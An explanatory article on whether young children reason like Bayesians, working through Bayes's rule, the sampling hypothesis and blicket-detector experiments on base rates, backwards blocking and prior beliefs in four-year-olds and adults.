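# Do young children reason like Bayesians, and how the answer depends on how the question is asked

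## What would it mean for a child to reason like a Bayesian?

A Bayesian reasoner starts with some degree of confidence in each of several possible explanations, then uses new evidence to shift confidence towards the explanations under which that evidence was more likely. The idea dates from the eighteenth-century work of Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace. Since about 2000, developmental psychologists have used it to describe how young children work out what causes what, what words mean and what other people want. For longer than that, other psychologists have collected evidence that adults handle probability badly when it is presented as a numerical problem.

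Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, contrasted these two bodies of findings. In Slate's *Why Your 4-Year-Old Is As Smart as Nate Silver* (2012), whose title refers to the American election forecaster, she asked, "If kids are so smart, why are adults so stupid?" She put the contrast more carefully in a review for scientists, *Scientific Thinking in Young Children* (2012), writing that adults have a hard time understanding statistics explicitly, while even very young infants can reason statistically in an implicit way. How puzzling the contrast remains depends on the difference between explicit and implicit reasoning, and on what a child must do to count as Bayesian.

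### The rule and a worked example

A hypothesis is a possible account of how things stand, for instance that a certain block makes a toy machine work. The prior is the probability a reasoner gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence at issue. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and the posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the reasoner has taken the evidence into account. Bayes's rule connects them. For a hypothesis h and data d, in the form that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives:

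P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ the sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′

The vertical bar means "given". The top line multiplies the likelihood by the prior, and the division makes the posteriors add up to 1, so becoming more confident in one hypothesis means becoming less confident in the others overall.

Suppose box A holds 4 red balls and 1 white, and box B holds 1 red and 4 white. Someone secretly picks a box and draws a red ball from it. The likelihood of red is 4/5 under A and 1/5 under B. If the two boxes were equally probable before the draw, the posterior probability of A is (4/5 × 1/2) ÷ (4/5 × 1/2 + 1/5 × 1/2), which is 4/5.

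With two hypotheses the arithmetic is easier in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A red ball is four times as likely from A as from B, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Prior odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, which gives a probability of 4/5 for A, as before. If the prior odds of A to B are instead 1 to 9, they become 4 to 9, and the posterior probability of A is 4/13, or about 0.31. The red ball roughly triples the probability of A, but B is still more likely.

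That 1-to-9 prior might come from a base rate, which is how common a property is in a population. If the experimenter chose at random from a cupboard with one A box and nine B boxes, the base rate of A boxes is 1 in 10, and a reasoner who knows this should use it as the prior. But the prior is what the reasoner believes before seeing the ball, so it can differ from the actual proportion in the cupboard. Two people with different priors can see the same red ball and name different boxes without either breaking the rule.

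Gopnik uses this to answer her puzzle. She argued in Slate that people's priors get stronger as they grow older, and reasonably so, which means new data has less influence. She and her colleagues gave four-year-olds and adults evidence for an initially improbable hypothesis about how a toy worked, and the four-year-olds were more likely to figure it out. In the box example, the adult has seen nine B boxes for every A and the child has seen none, so after one red ball the child says A and the adult says B. The child looks cleverer if the box happens to be A, but if B boxes really are nine times as common, the adult will be right more often over many draws.

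The statistician Andrew Gelman found this plausible for the toy but objected to it as a general explanation. Gelman (2012) argued in *I notice a slightly garbled version of Bayesian inference which provokes some thoughts* that when a Bayesian inference goes wrong, the prior is not necessarily the cause, because the prior enters the calculation once and the likelihood enters again with every data point. The box example illustrates this. If the experimenter returns the ball and draws again from the same box, each further red multiplies the odds by 4, so odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, then 16 to 9, then 64 to 9. The odds still favour B after one red ball, but not after two. An adult who still favours B after five must have started with a much stronger prior for B, or has the wrong idea of what the boxes contain, or is not following the rule. Gelman suspected in particular that people think in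 discrete alternatives about a world of continuous, varying effects, which would produce predictable errors even in someone who updated perfectly among the alternatives.

Gopnik's answer, that adults have strong priors, could explain why they fail to figure out how an unusual toy works, but it does much less to explain why they get a problem wrong when its first line gives them the prior.

### Four things the claim can mean

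Researchers who say that children are Bayesian may be making any of four claims. The most modest is that children's beliefs move in the right direction, so that seeing a red ball makes box A seem more probable. Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development*, count this among the basic requirements of any proper reasoning, along with consistency between different routes to the same conclusion. The requirement is easy to meet because it concerns only the direction of the change, so a child who goes from 10 per cent to 11 meets it, as does a child who goes from 10 per cent to 99.

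A more demanding claim is that children weigh the prior and the evidence together. Suppose a child sees a red ball and is 80 per cent sure it came from an A box, whether A boxes are common or rare. Her beliefs move the right way in both cases, but she ignores how common each kind of box is, which is called base-rate neglect. To rule this out, an experimenter has to vary the prior while holding the evidence fixed, and see whether her answer changes.

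Another claim is that children revise their beliefs by the amount Bayes' rule prescribes. Imagine a child who averages her prior with the 4/5 that the red ball alone would suggest. With even priors she arrives at 0.65, and with a prior of 1 in 10 she arrives at 0.45. She uses both sources and is rightly less confident in the rarer box. But the correct figures are 0.80 and 0.31, so she is too cautious in the first case and too easily swayed in the second. According to OECS, experiments in the 1960s found that adults revised their beliefs in a way consistent with Bayesian inference but more slowly than the rule prescribes, which the experimenters named conservatism.

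Finally, the claim may be that children can state or compute the answer. This is more a separate ability than a further stage of the same one. A child could act on a well-judged belief without being able to give a number, and a student who has memorised the formula could write down 4/13 and still bet on A. Gopnik does not make this claim for preschoolers. In her review, she wrote that they revise hypotheses in response to probabilistic evidence without necessarily knowing that they are doing so, and that the same is true of ordinary adults.

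A good part of the puzzle comes from comparing children on one claim with adults on another. The adults' well-known errors come largely from tasks that require them to calculate an explicit probability from other stated probabilities. According to OECS, Bayesian models have mostly succeeded with other kinds of questions, such as whether an object belongs to a category or whether one thing causes another. This mismatch probably doesn't explain everything, since adults also misjudge some problems after seeing the cases one at a time. But because the tasks differ, a four-year-old's success with a toy does not by itself contradict a doctor's failure with a percentage.

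### Getting the right answer without doing the sum

A child could satisfy the claims about direction, weighing and amounts without multiplying probabilities. Researchers usually explain this with a distinction that the vision scientist David Marr drew in 1982 between the computational level of explanation (what problem a system solves, and what the ideal solution would be) and the algorithmic level (the steps by which the system gets there). Nearly all Bayesian models of children belong to the computational level. Perfors and colleagues hold that such models would remain useful even if the brain could not approximate Bayesian inference, because researchers must specify an ideal before they can measure how people depart from it.

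Children probably don't carry out the full calculation. Two boxes are easy, but if each of ten blocks may or may not work a machine, there are 1,024 combinations to consider. Bonawitz, Gopnik and colleagues say in *Rational Randomness* that exact inference over large sets of hypotheses would be impossible for a child. They propose that a learner instead draws one or a few hypotheses, in proportion to their posterior probability, and answers from those. They call this shortcut the sampling hypothesis.

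A child could draw a guess in proportion to the posterior without first working out the posterior, as a simplified procedure for the two boxes shows. Suppose 100 children each make a private guess in line with the 1-to-9 prior, so that 10 guess A and 90 guess B. The experimenter draws a red ball. Each child keeps her guess with a probability equal to the likelihood of red under it, so 8 of the 10 who guessed A keep it, as do 18 of the 90 who guessed B. The ratio of A to B among the kept guesses is 8 to 18, or 4 to 9, the correct posterior odds. The other 74 children guess again from the same prior and face the same test, and this repeats until every child has kept a guess. The ratio in each round is 4 to 9 on average, so about 31 of the 100 children end up saying A. No child has to hold more than one hypothesis at a time or calculate the 0.31 probability of A.

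A related procedure, "win-stay, lose-shift", has some experimental support. The learner keeps a guess until the evidence counts against it, then draws another. In *Probabilistic models, learning algorithms, and response variability*, Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) report a proof that a group of learners using this strategy reproduces the exact Bayesian answer. They also describe an experiment in which preschoolers guessed again after each new piece of evidence, and each child's guesses depended on the previous ones as the strategy predicts.

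This changes how one should read a result such as "80 per cent of children chose A". The children might have been sampling, or they might all have aimed for the single best answer and sometimes made mistakes. Stephanie Denison and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in experiments published in 2013. Children watched a mix of red and blue chips go into a bag. The bag was tipped so that one chip fell unseen into a machine, and the children guessed its colour. If they always aimed for the more likely colour, they should have chosen red about equally often whether it made up 95 or 75 per cent of the chips. But they chose red less often as its probability fell.

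A further version tested whether the children were basing their guesses only on how many chips of each colour they had seen. One container held 2 blue chips and the other held 14 red and 6 blue, and the experimenter picked a container at random. Blue chips made up 8 of the 22, or 36 per cent, but the chance of drawing blue was 65 per cent, because half the time the draw came from the all-blue container. The children's guesses followed the 65 per cent chance of drawing blue.

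This is decent evidence that the amounts match across a group, but a group of 100 children could also show an 80–20 split if 80 were certain of one answer and 20 were certain of the other. Bonawitz and colleagues observe that individual children change their answers from trial to trial, which counts somewhat against this reading. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) describes the sampling hypothesis as the currently accepted model of how children infer rules, and treats it as a special case of a broader model in which learners may also doubt the evidence.

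### What each way of asking can test

An experiment's elicitation method, the way it draws out an answer, limits what its results can show. Gopnik attributes some of the older pessimism about preschoolers to the method of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who asked them open-ended questions about hypothetical scenarios. She says they show more knowledge when asked focused questions about real examples.

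| Elicitation method | What the child does | What it can test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking time | Looks for longer at some outcomes than at others | Direction; weighing, if the design varies the prior |
| Pupil dilation | Watches an outcome while a camera records the pupils | Direction and weighing; amounts, if a model predicts the surprise on each trial |
| Choice or prediction | Picks a box, a block or a colour | Direction, if the child chooses before and after the evidence; weighing, if the design varies the prior; amounts, through the share of children giving each answer |
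| Yes or no | Judges whether a block works the machine | As for choice |
| Action or play | Makes a machine go, hands over a toy, explores | Direction and weighing; amounts, through how often children take each action |
| Explanation | Gives a reason in words | Part of the claim about stating the answer |
| Number | States a chance or a count | Stating or computing the answer; amounts, if the child understands the scale |

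Researchers can measure looking times long before children can speak, but these measurements often don't test whether children revise their beliefs. Eight-month-olds look longer when an experimenter takes mostly red balls from a box of mostly white ones. They appear to register that the sample was improbable given the box, which is sensitivity to a likelihood, one ingredient of Bayes's rule. Testing whether they would also move from one hypothesis to another requires a further experiment.

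Pupil dilation offers a finer measure, because a model can predict how surprised a particular child should be. *Seeing the Error in My "Bayes"* (2023) used a pretest to estimate how strongly each child believed that an object's size, material or mass determines how much water it displaces, with random guessing as a fourth possibility. It updated those estimates by Bayes's rule after every trial and compared the predicted surprise with the dilation of the child's pupils. *Do it yourself* (2025) estimates individual priors in the same way. *Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information to predict others' actions* (Kayhan, Heil and colleagues, 2019) compared toddlers' pupil dilation with a model that combined those three sources. Such designs can test quantitative predictions for each child, but they assume that the pretest has captured the prior and that pupils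 track surprise.

Word problems are at the other extreme. *Basic understanding of posterior probability* (Girotto and Pighin, 2015) gives a typical example. Four per cent of the women who take a prenatal test are carrying a child with a chromosomal anomaly. The test is positive for 75 per cent of them and for 12.5 per cent of the others. Emma tests positive; what is the probability that her child has the anomaly? Of all women tested, 3 per cent are carrying a child with the anomaly and test positive, and 12 per cent test positive but are not, so the answer is 3/15, or 20 per cent. Very few people, including health professionals, answer correctly. Girotto and Pighin object that respondents don't revise anything in this task, because they receive every figure at once and produce a single number. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence about how they would revise their beliefs if they formed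 a view first and learned the test result afterwards.

Their alternative requires no numbers. A box holds three square green chips, one square red chip and four round red chips. The experimenter asks the child which colour she will draw without looking. Red is the better guess, because five of the eight chips are red. She then draws a chip, keeps it hidden in her hand and says it feels square. Green is now the better guess, because three of the four square chips are green, and five-year-olds switch their guess to green.

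This is a clean test of direction, but it cannot show that the children weighed the prior. A child who ignored how many chips of each colour there were would also say green, since every green chip is square and only one red chip in five is. If the box held twenty red chips, five of them square, and the same three green ones, that child would still say green, but red would be the better guess by five to three. Testing whether children weigh the prior requires this kind of conflict. Experimenters can create one for four-year-olds with the blicket detector, a toy machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts the right blocks on it, because they can decide how many of the blocks a child sees will work.

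## Do four-year-olds use base rates when they work out what makes a machine go?

Gopnik and David Sobel, a psychologist now at Brown University, introduced the blicket detector in 2000. Blickets are the blocks that set off the machine, and they can look exactly like the other blocks. The experimenter secretly controls which blocks are blickets. A child has expectations about toys in general, but she has never heard of a blicket.

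### What follows when A works without B

In most of these experiments, the experimenter puts two new blocks, A and B, on the machine together, and it goes. She then puts A on alone, and it goes again. Then she asks the child whether B is a blicket.

Psychologists call this sequence backwards blocking, a name from research on conditioning. *Cue Competition Effects and Young Children's Causal and Counterfactual Inferences* (McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues, 2009) illustrates ordinary blocking with a food allergy. A patient reacts after eating nuts, and later reacts after eating nuts and cheese. The nuts already explain the second reaction, which blocks the conclusion that cheese also caused it. In backwards blocking, the meal of nuts and cheese comes first, and the learner has to revise an opinion about cheese after seeing a reaction to nuts alone.

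Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues (2011), in *Bayes and blickets*, worked out what a Bayesian should conclude about the blocks. They assumed that the machine goes if and only if at least one blicket is on it, which they call the activation law. They also assumed that each block has the same probability r of being a blicket, whatever the other blocks are. They set r, the learner's prior, equal to the base rate the learner has seen. This setup gives four hypotheses.

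| Hypothesis | Prior | After A and B work together | After A also works alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither is a blicket | (1−r)² | 0 | 0 |
| Only A is | r(1−r) | (1−r)/(2−r) | 1−r |
| Only B is | r(1−r) | (1−r)/(2−r) | 0 |
| Both are | r² | r/(2−r) | r |

Because the machine makes no errors, the likelihood of each event under each hypothesis is either 1 or 0. Applying Bayes's rule therefore means ruling out the hypotheses that an event contradicts and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. The joint success rules out "neither". The other three priors add up to r(2−r), and the two that include A add up to r, so A's probability is r/[r(2−r)], or 1/(2−r). B's probability is the same. When A works alone, that also rules out "only B". The two remaining priors add up to r, and "both" contributes r² of that, so B's probability is r²/r, or r.

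If r = 1/6, then among 36 pairs of blocks we would expect neither block to be a blicket in 25, only A in 5, only B in 5, and both in 1. When A and B together make the machine go, at least one of them must be a blicket. That leaves 11 pairs, and A is a blicket in 6 of them. When A also makes the machine go by itself, only those 6 pairs remain, and B is a blicket in 1 of them.

| Probability of being a blicket | r = 1/6 | r = 5/6 |
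| --- | --- | --- |
| Either block, before any test | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Either block, after A and B work together | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| A, after it works alone | 1 | 1 |
| B, after A works alone | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The probability that B is a blicket rises when A and B activate the machine together, because at least one of them must be a blicket. It falls back to the base rate, r, once A activates the machine alone, but no lower, because A being a blicket isn't evidence against B being one. When blickets are common, r is already high, so B's probability changes little at either step.

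### Two blocks in twelve, or ten

Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik tried this with three- and four-year-olds in 2004. *Domain-Specific Causal Knowledge and Children's Reasoning about Possibility* (Sobel, 2011) describes the design. The experimenter put twelve identical blocks on the machine. For some children two of the twelve made it go, and for others ten did. She also showed that the machine would go if at least one of the blocks on it was a blicket. Then she took out two new blocks of the same kind and ran the backwards blocking sequence.

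All the children called A a blicket. Four-year-olds called B a blicket about 80 per cent of the time when blickets were common and about 20 per cent when they were rare. Both groups saw the same thing happen to A and B, so children who ignored base rates would have given the same answers in both groups. The percentages are also close to the model's 83 and 17, as the sampling hypothesis predicts.

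There is reason to be careful about how much this shows, because the children heard the base rate described as well as seeing it. Griffiths and colleagues later reused the training for rare blickets and printed its script, in which the experimenter says at the start that "only a few of these are blickets" and repeats the point at the end. The children also sorted the twelve blocks into two boxes as they went, so they could see how many of each kind there were.

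The other reason is that the sequence ends with no net evidence about B. B's posterior probability equals its prior, so a child can answer correctly by remembering that most of these blocks don't work. She has to notice that what happened to A leaves open whether B works, which is an achievement at four, but she doesn't have to weigh the base rate against conflicting evidence.

### Why three-year-olds answered differently

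Three-year-olds called B a blicket about 80 per cent of the time in both conditions. Sobel suggests that they lacked the activation law, the assumption that a blicket always sets off the machine. If a blicket can fail, A might have failed when the two blocks were on the machine together, and B might have set it off. The machine's activation with both blocks would then still be some evidence that B was a blicket, even after A had worked alone. The children might instead have been unable to use base rates at all.

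Assuming that the machine is unreliable moves the prediction in the right direction, but only slightly. Suppose each blicket works only half the time and other blocks never work. With a base rate of 1/6, the sequence leaves B with a probability of 0.23 instead of 0.17, and showing the joint success twice raises this only to 0.31. An unreliable machine therefore can't by itself explain a rise from 17 per cent to 80. Sobel's account also needs its other claim, that children who don't expect a stable connection between blickets and the machine go by association, since the machine went every time B was on it.

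Some of the evidence that three-year-olds lack this expectation comes from what they believe about the insides of blocks. Sobel, Yoachim and colleagues (2007) found in *The Blicket Within* that four-year-olds expected a block's power to go with its internal part when an experimenter moved that part to another block. In a related task, an experimenter showed children two identical blocks and one that looked different. The different block and one of the identical blocks made the machine go. She opened the identical block that worked, showed the children something inside, and asked which other block had the same inside. Four-year-olds chose the different block, which also worked, while three-year-olds chose the identical one, which didn't.

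If three-year-olds ignore base rates because they know too little about machines, they should do better with something they understand. In *When Mr. Blicket Wants It, Children Are Bayesian*, Sobel and Munro (2006) put a cardboard face on the detector, introduced it as Mr. Blicket, and talked with it briefly while it lit up in reply. When it lit up under a block, that meant Mr. Blicket liked the block. He liked two of the first twelve blocks, then A and B together, then A alone. Of 25 three-year-olds, 11 (44 per cent) said that he liked B, compared with 13 of the 16 (81 per cent) who had seen the ordinary machine and rare blickets in 2004. When Mr. Blicket liked ten of the twelve, Sobel reports, 93 per cent said that he liked B.

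The face alone didn't produce the improvement. With rare blocks, 72 per cent of three-year-olds still accepted B when the experimenter said Mr. Blicket was "thinking about" each block instead of liking it. The figure was the same with a faceless machine that lit up spontaneously. Sobel argues that three-year-olds understand desires, and expect them to be stable, before they understand thoughts. Among ninety children in the rare conditions, those who more often matched a block's inside to its power were also more likely to answer in line with the base rate, even after the researchers controlled for measures of general cognition.

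This makes it implausible that three-year-olds are generally unable to use base rates. But 44 per cent is still well above 17 per cent, so Mr. Blicket brought the children's answers only part of the way towards the model's predictions.

### Association and deduction

A child could reach many of the same answers without anything resembling Bayes's rule. One possibility is associative learning, in which she builds up a strength of connection between each block and the music. The best-known version, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, adjusts the strengths of the blocks present on each trial according to how surprising the outcome is:

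change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − total strength of the blocks present)

The outcome is 1 if the machine goes and 0 if it doesn't. With a learning rate of 0.3 and strengths that start at 0, A and B each rise to 0.3 when they make the machine go together. When A then makes it go alone, A's strength rises, but B's stays at 0.3 because B isn't there. B's strength would also stay at 0.3 if A had failed. Yet in another of the 2004 experiments, children were much more likely to call B a blicket when A failed alone than when it succeeded.

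Later associative models avoid this problem by letting the strength of an absent block change. They still have trouble explaining the effect of the base rate, because A and B are new blocks with no history. The obvious fix is to let learning spread between blocks that look alike, so that after ten identical blocks have worked, a child might expect music from any block of that kind. Griffiths and colleagues mention shared features as one way to extend associative theory, but they didn't test such a model. The effect of the base rate on four-year-olds therefore counts against existing associative models more than against associative learning in general.

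The other rival explanation is that children use deduction and fall back on the base rate where logic doesn't settle the matter. In backwards blocking, A made the machine go by itself, so the child concludes that A is a blicket. Logic doesn't settle whether B is one too, so she goes by whether most blocks are blickets. This procedure and Bayes's rule give the same final answers in this task, so the 2004 experiment can't distinguish them.

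Adults can give ratings at every stage, which provides a fuller test. Griffiths and colleagues told sixty students that some golf pencils contained "super lead", which a disguised coffee maker could detect. Five groups saw base rates from 1/6 to 5/6 among the first twelve pencils. They then rated two new pencils from 1 to 7 before any test, after the pair set off the detector, and after one of them did so alone. The mean ratings correlated at 0.97 with the model's predictions over thirty judgments. The model had no free parameters, because the researchers fixed r at the proportion each group had seen.

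The more detailed results mostly fitted the model too. The joint success reliably raised ratings in the groups with base rates of 1/6 and 1/3, where the model predicts the largest rise. Every participant then gave A the maximum rating, and ratings of B returned to their starting level in four of the five groups. In the group with a base rate of 1/2, they fell slightly below it. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that these students may have reasoned that half the pencils were duds and A wasn't, so B must be, which is closer to deduction than to Bayes's rule.

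### When no block goes on alone

To separate the accounts, Griffiths and colleagues needed a sequence in which logic alone doesn't determine whether any single block sets off the machine. They used three new blocks: A and B set off the machine together, then A and C did. The accounts lead to different predictions for children trained with a base rate of 1/6.

The Bayesian calculation now has eight hypotheses. Out of 216 imaginary sets of three blocks, 41 are consistent with both events. A is the only blicket in 25 of them, A and B are blickets in 5, A and C in 5, B and C in 5, and all three in 1. The probability that A is a blicket is therefore 36/41, or 0.88. For B and C, it is 11/41 each, or 0.27. The simplest explanation for both successes is that A, the block they share, is the only blicket, but this isn't certain.

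Twenty adults rated the pencils from 0 to 10 at each stage, and their mean ratings correlated with the model at 0.98. Griffiths and colleagues also tested sixteen four-year-olds, who sorted each block into a box for blickets or a box for the rest. Children couldn't give stable ratings partway through, so the experimenter ran a separate trial with two more blocks, X and Y, which ended after they set off the machine together. X and Y were then in the same position as A and B after the first event.

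| Block | Model, r = 1/6 | Adults' mean rating, divided by 10 | Four-year-olds calling it a blicket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any block, before testing | 0.17 | 0.25 | Not asked |
| A block seen only in one successful pair (X or Y for the children) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 87% |
| A, after both pairs | 0.88 | 0.67 | 87% |
| B, after both pairs | 0.27 | 0.34 | 63% |
| C, after both pairs | 0.27 | 0.34 (average of B and C) | 50% |

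The adults' figures rise and fall with the model's but cover a narrower range. They gave A 0.67, compared with the model's 0.88, a shortfall that resembles the conservatism in the 1960s experiments. The correlation can still be 0.98 because compressing all the ratings uniformly, such as by moving each one halfway towards 5, would not change it.

The children's answers fit the model's ordering only roughly. They called A, X and Y blickets more often than B and C, but they treated X and Y just like A, even though the model gives A a much higher probability. The levels fit less well than the ordering. Children called a block from a single successful pair a blicket 87 per cent of the time, where the model gives a probability of 0.55. Since 14 of the 16 children called X a blicket and 14 called Y one, at least 12 must have called both blickets. The model gives that combination a probability of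 1/11. It is a strange conclusion for children who had just heard that most of the blocks were duds and had watched a blicket and a dud set off the machine together.

Neither of the usual assumptions about how children turn a posterior into an answer explains the discrepancy. Nearly all of these children accepted X, and at least half accepted each of B and C. If they had sampled their answers from the posterior, as preschoolers seemed to do in Denison and colleagues' coloured-chip study, *Rational variability in children's causal inferences*, about 55 per cent would have accepted X and 27 per cent would have accepted B. If they had all given the likelier answer, nearly all would have accepted X, but nearly all would have rejected B and C.

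The model would fit noticeably better with a higher prior. With r at 0.46, it gives 0.80 for A, 0.65 for X and Y, and 0.57 for B and C. But the same training had apparently convinced four-year-olds in 2004 that blickets were rare, and a model is harder to refute if its prior can be chosen after the results are known.

The rivals have their own difficulties with these results.

| Account | B in backwards blocking | After the AB and AC pairs, with X and Y for comparison |
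| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes's rule | Depends on the base rate | A highest, then X and Y, then B and C equal |
| Rescorla–Wagner association | Doesn't depend on the base rate | A highest, then B, X and Y equal, then C |
| Deduction, then base rates | Depends on the base rate | All five at the base rate |
| Four-year-olds | Depended on the base rate | A, X and Y equal, then B, then C |

Deduction with a fallback explains these results worst. It can't account for why children preferred A to C, or why they accepted X and Y so readily when the base rate was 1 in 6. A child who deduced the answer by assuming as few blickets as possible might settle on A alone after the two pairs, but would choose only one of X and Y, and most of these children chose both.

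The results lean towards the Bayesian ordering but don't rule out association. With the learning rate of 0.3, association puts A at 0.51, B at 0.30 and C at 0.21 after two pairs, and X and Y also finish at 0.30. The cleanest comparison is therefore B against X and Y, which should be equal under association but differ under Bayes's rule. Children accepted B less often than X and Y, 63 per cent against 87, but with sixteen children the difference wasn't statistically significant. The difference was significant for C, and for B and C together, but association also puts C slightly lower than X and Y.

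### A machine that sometimes fails

Griffiths and colleagues then changed what people believed about the machine itself. During training, one group saw a reliable machine, which each object set off either every time or never. The other group saw an unreliable machine, which some objects set off on only one or two of three attempts. In both groups, five of the six objects worked at least once, and the experimenter labelled them accordingly.

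In the main test, block A activated the machine on its own, block B failed to, and then the two together activated it twice. B's failure shows that it isn't a blicket if the machine is reliable, but if the machine is unreliable, B might be a blicket that happened to fail. The 24 adults gave B an average rating of 0.58 out of 10 in the reliable condition and 3.75 in the unreliable one. Among 24 four-year-olds, the share of answers calling B a blicket was 8 per cent in the reliable condition and 79 per cent in the unreliable one. Prior knowledge therefore had a large effect on how children interpreted identical events, which theories based only on how often blocks and music occur together don't predict.

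In two comparison trials, B failed to activate the machine once in one trial and three times in the other, and was never placed on it with A. The researchers assumed that on an unreliable machine a blicket works nine times in ten and any other block one time in ten, and they set r to 5/6. With these values, Bayes's rule gives the figures in the first column.

| What people saw of B on the unreliable machine | Model | Adults' mean rating, divided by 10 | Four-year-olds calling B a blicket |
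| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed once alone, then worked twice with A | 0.40 | 0.38 | 79% |
| Failed once alone | 0.36 | 0.43 | 21% |
| Failed three times alone | 0.01 | 0.09 | 17% |

Adults' answers are close to the model's in every row. Children didn't distinguish one failure from three, which the researchers acknowledge is inconsistent with their model. They suggest that six trials with three blocks each may have overtaxed four-year-olds, or that yes-or-no answers were too coarse. The larger departure from the model is between the first two rows. In the model, B's two joint successes with A add almost nothing to the probability that B is a blicket, because A is nearly certain to be one and would probably have set off the machine by itself, but they raised the children's figure from 21 per cent to 79.

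X and Y produced the same kind of excess. Four-year-olds seem to give a block far too much credit for being on the machine with another block when the machine goes. In the unreliable condition, they may also have learned a simple rule from the training, where inconsistent blocks always failed first and worked later, and the experimenter always called them blickets. A child who concluded that a block is a blicket if it fails and is later on the machine when the music plays would accept B in the first row and reject it in the other two. This experiment can't rule out that children used this rule.

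The adults' ratings also show that a model can correlate highly with the data and still fail to predict the effect being tested. The Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.996 with the ratings. Causal power, a measure that estimates a cause's strength from how often the effect occurs with and without it, had a correlation of 0.956, even though it gives the same value for B whether the machine is reliable or not. Its correlation was high anyway because most of the variation in the ratings came from the difference between A and B, which is easy to predict.

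### Better controls and more blocks

McCormack and colleagues questioned whether the earlier work had demonstrated backwards blocking. Several comparisons were between children's ratings of B after A had worked alone and after A had failed alone. But if A fails, B must be a blicket, so the difference could come entirely from children rating B higher in that case. The proper control is a pair of blocks that works together and is not tested further. With controls of this kind, McCormack and colleagues found backwards blocking in five- and six-year-olds but not in four-year-olds. They also report that Tom Beckers and colleagues, testing three-year-olds in 2009, found no backwards blocking with either of two kinds of question. When A failed alone, however, the three-year-olds showed some sign of crediting B when asked to choose a block to make the machine go, but not when asked whether each block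 was a blicket.

This criticism doesn't apply to the comparison between two blocks in twelve and ten in twelve, which holds the sequence constant and changes only the base rate. A failure to find blocking also doesn't necessarily count against a Bayesian account. At a base rate of 5/6, the model lowers the probability of B only from 0.86 to 0.83, too small a drop to detect with any reasonable number of yes-or-no answers. At 1/6, it lowers it from 0.55 to 0.17. Even three-year-olds showed blocking when Sobel and Munro taught them that Mr. Blicket liked few things and included an untested pair, X and Y, as a control. The children accepted X and Y 80 per cent of the time and B only 44 per cent.

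Adding blocks creates a different problem, because each one doubles the number of hypotheses but adds only one association. Benton, Kamper and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater*, showed five- and six-year-olds three animated shapes that set off a machine together. When one of the three then set it off alone, children were less willing to call the other two blickets than in control trials where an unrelated fourth shape set it off, which suggests they weren't ignoring the new event. When two of the three set it off together instead, children's opinion of the remaining shape didn't reliably change.

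A Bayesian would treat the two cases alike. Whichever shapes go on the second time, their success accounts for the first event, and the probability for any shape left out returns to its base rate, falling from 0.57 to 0.50 in both cases when r = 1/2. The model therefore doesn't explain why children would revise in one case and not the other, whereas a limit on how much they can keep track of does. Benton and colleagues concluded that children fall back on association when a task becomes demanding. Their associative model fitted better overall, but not by much. Its typical error was 0.15 against 0.17 for the Bayesian model in the easier experiment, and 0.13 against 0.16 in the harder one. For some subsets of trials, the Bayesian model fitted as well or better.

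Benton and colleagues hadn't taught the children a base rate, so they had to try the Bayesian model with priors ranging from 0.5 to 1. A follow-up, *Encouraging Bayesian inference in a task that assesses 5- and 6-year-olds’ Backwards Blocking*, taught children how common blickets were before showing them the complicated sequences. The base rate influenced their judgments there too.

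## How far do a child's starting beliefs decide what the child learns?

In the blicket experiments, the researchers gave children a prior by showing them how many blocks set off a toy. But most of what a child believes about causes comes from her own life. She may expect that a block has to touch a toy to set it off, or that tummy aches come from food. An experimenter can't choose how strong such a belief is, and it may be much stronger than one formed by watching twelve blocks.

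Suppose a child knows that a toy can be lit by touching it with a block or by hovering a block above it. One action works two times in three and the other one time in three, but the child doesn't know which is better. An experimenter hovers one block above the toy three times and touches the toy with another block six times, and the toy lights up twice each way. Each success for hovering doubles the odds that hovering is the better action, and each failure halves them. The reverse holds for touching. Hovering had one more success than failures, which doubles the odds, and touching had two more failures than successes, which multiplies them by 4. A Bayesian child would therefore multiply their starting odds for hovering by 8.

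| Demonstrations seen | Probability that hovering is better, from even odds | The same, from odds of 20 to 1 for touching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| 18 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 27 | over 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 36 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

After nine demonstrations, one learner bets on hovering and the other on touching, and neither has made a mistake. After eighteen they agree.

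### Touching and waving

Kushnir and Gopnik (2007), in *Conditional probability versus spatial contiguity in causal learning*, showed each of sixteen four-year-olds four sets of nine demonstrations with these success rates, using two new blocks in each set. After every set, the experimenter asked which block worked best. At the end, she handed the child another new block and asked the child to make the toy go.

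The children chose the hovering block 69 per cent of the time. Both blocks had lit up the toy twice, so a child who counted only successes would have had no reason to prefer either. The children did better at first, with 14 of the 16 choosing the hovering block after the first set and 9 after the last, a drop the researchers attributed to tiredness. But when the children had to light up the toy themselves, only 7 of the 16 held the block above it.

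A related experiment gives a rough idea of their prior. The experimenter gave a block to each of 32 other four-year-olds, who had not yet seen the toy work, and asked them to make the toy go. Twenty-one put the block on top of the toy and three held it above. If that reflects odds of 7 to 1 for touching, 36 demonstrations should have shifted the odds to about 585 to 1 for hovering, and nearly every child who saw them should have held the block above the toy. Most didn't, and a prior of this size can't explain why.

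The children may have been learning about the blocks instead of the actions. Within each set, one block only ever touched the toy and the other only ever hovered, so a child could decide that one block was better and learn little about what to do with a new one. The question "which one works best?" encourages her to compare the blocks. If only the blocks mattered, the hovering block would be the better one in all four sets by chance one time in sixteen, so the evidence about actions is much weaker than the calculation in my table implies.

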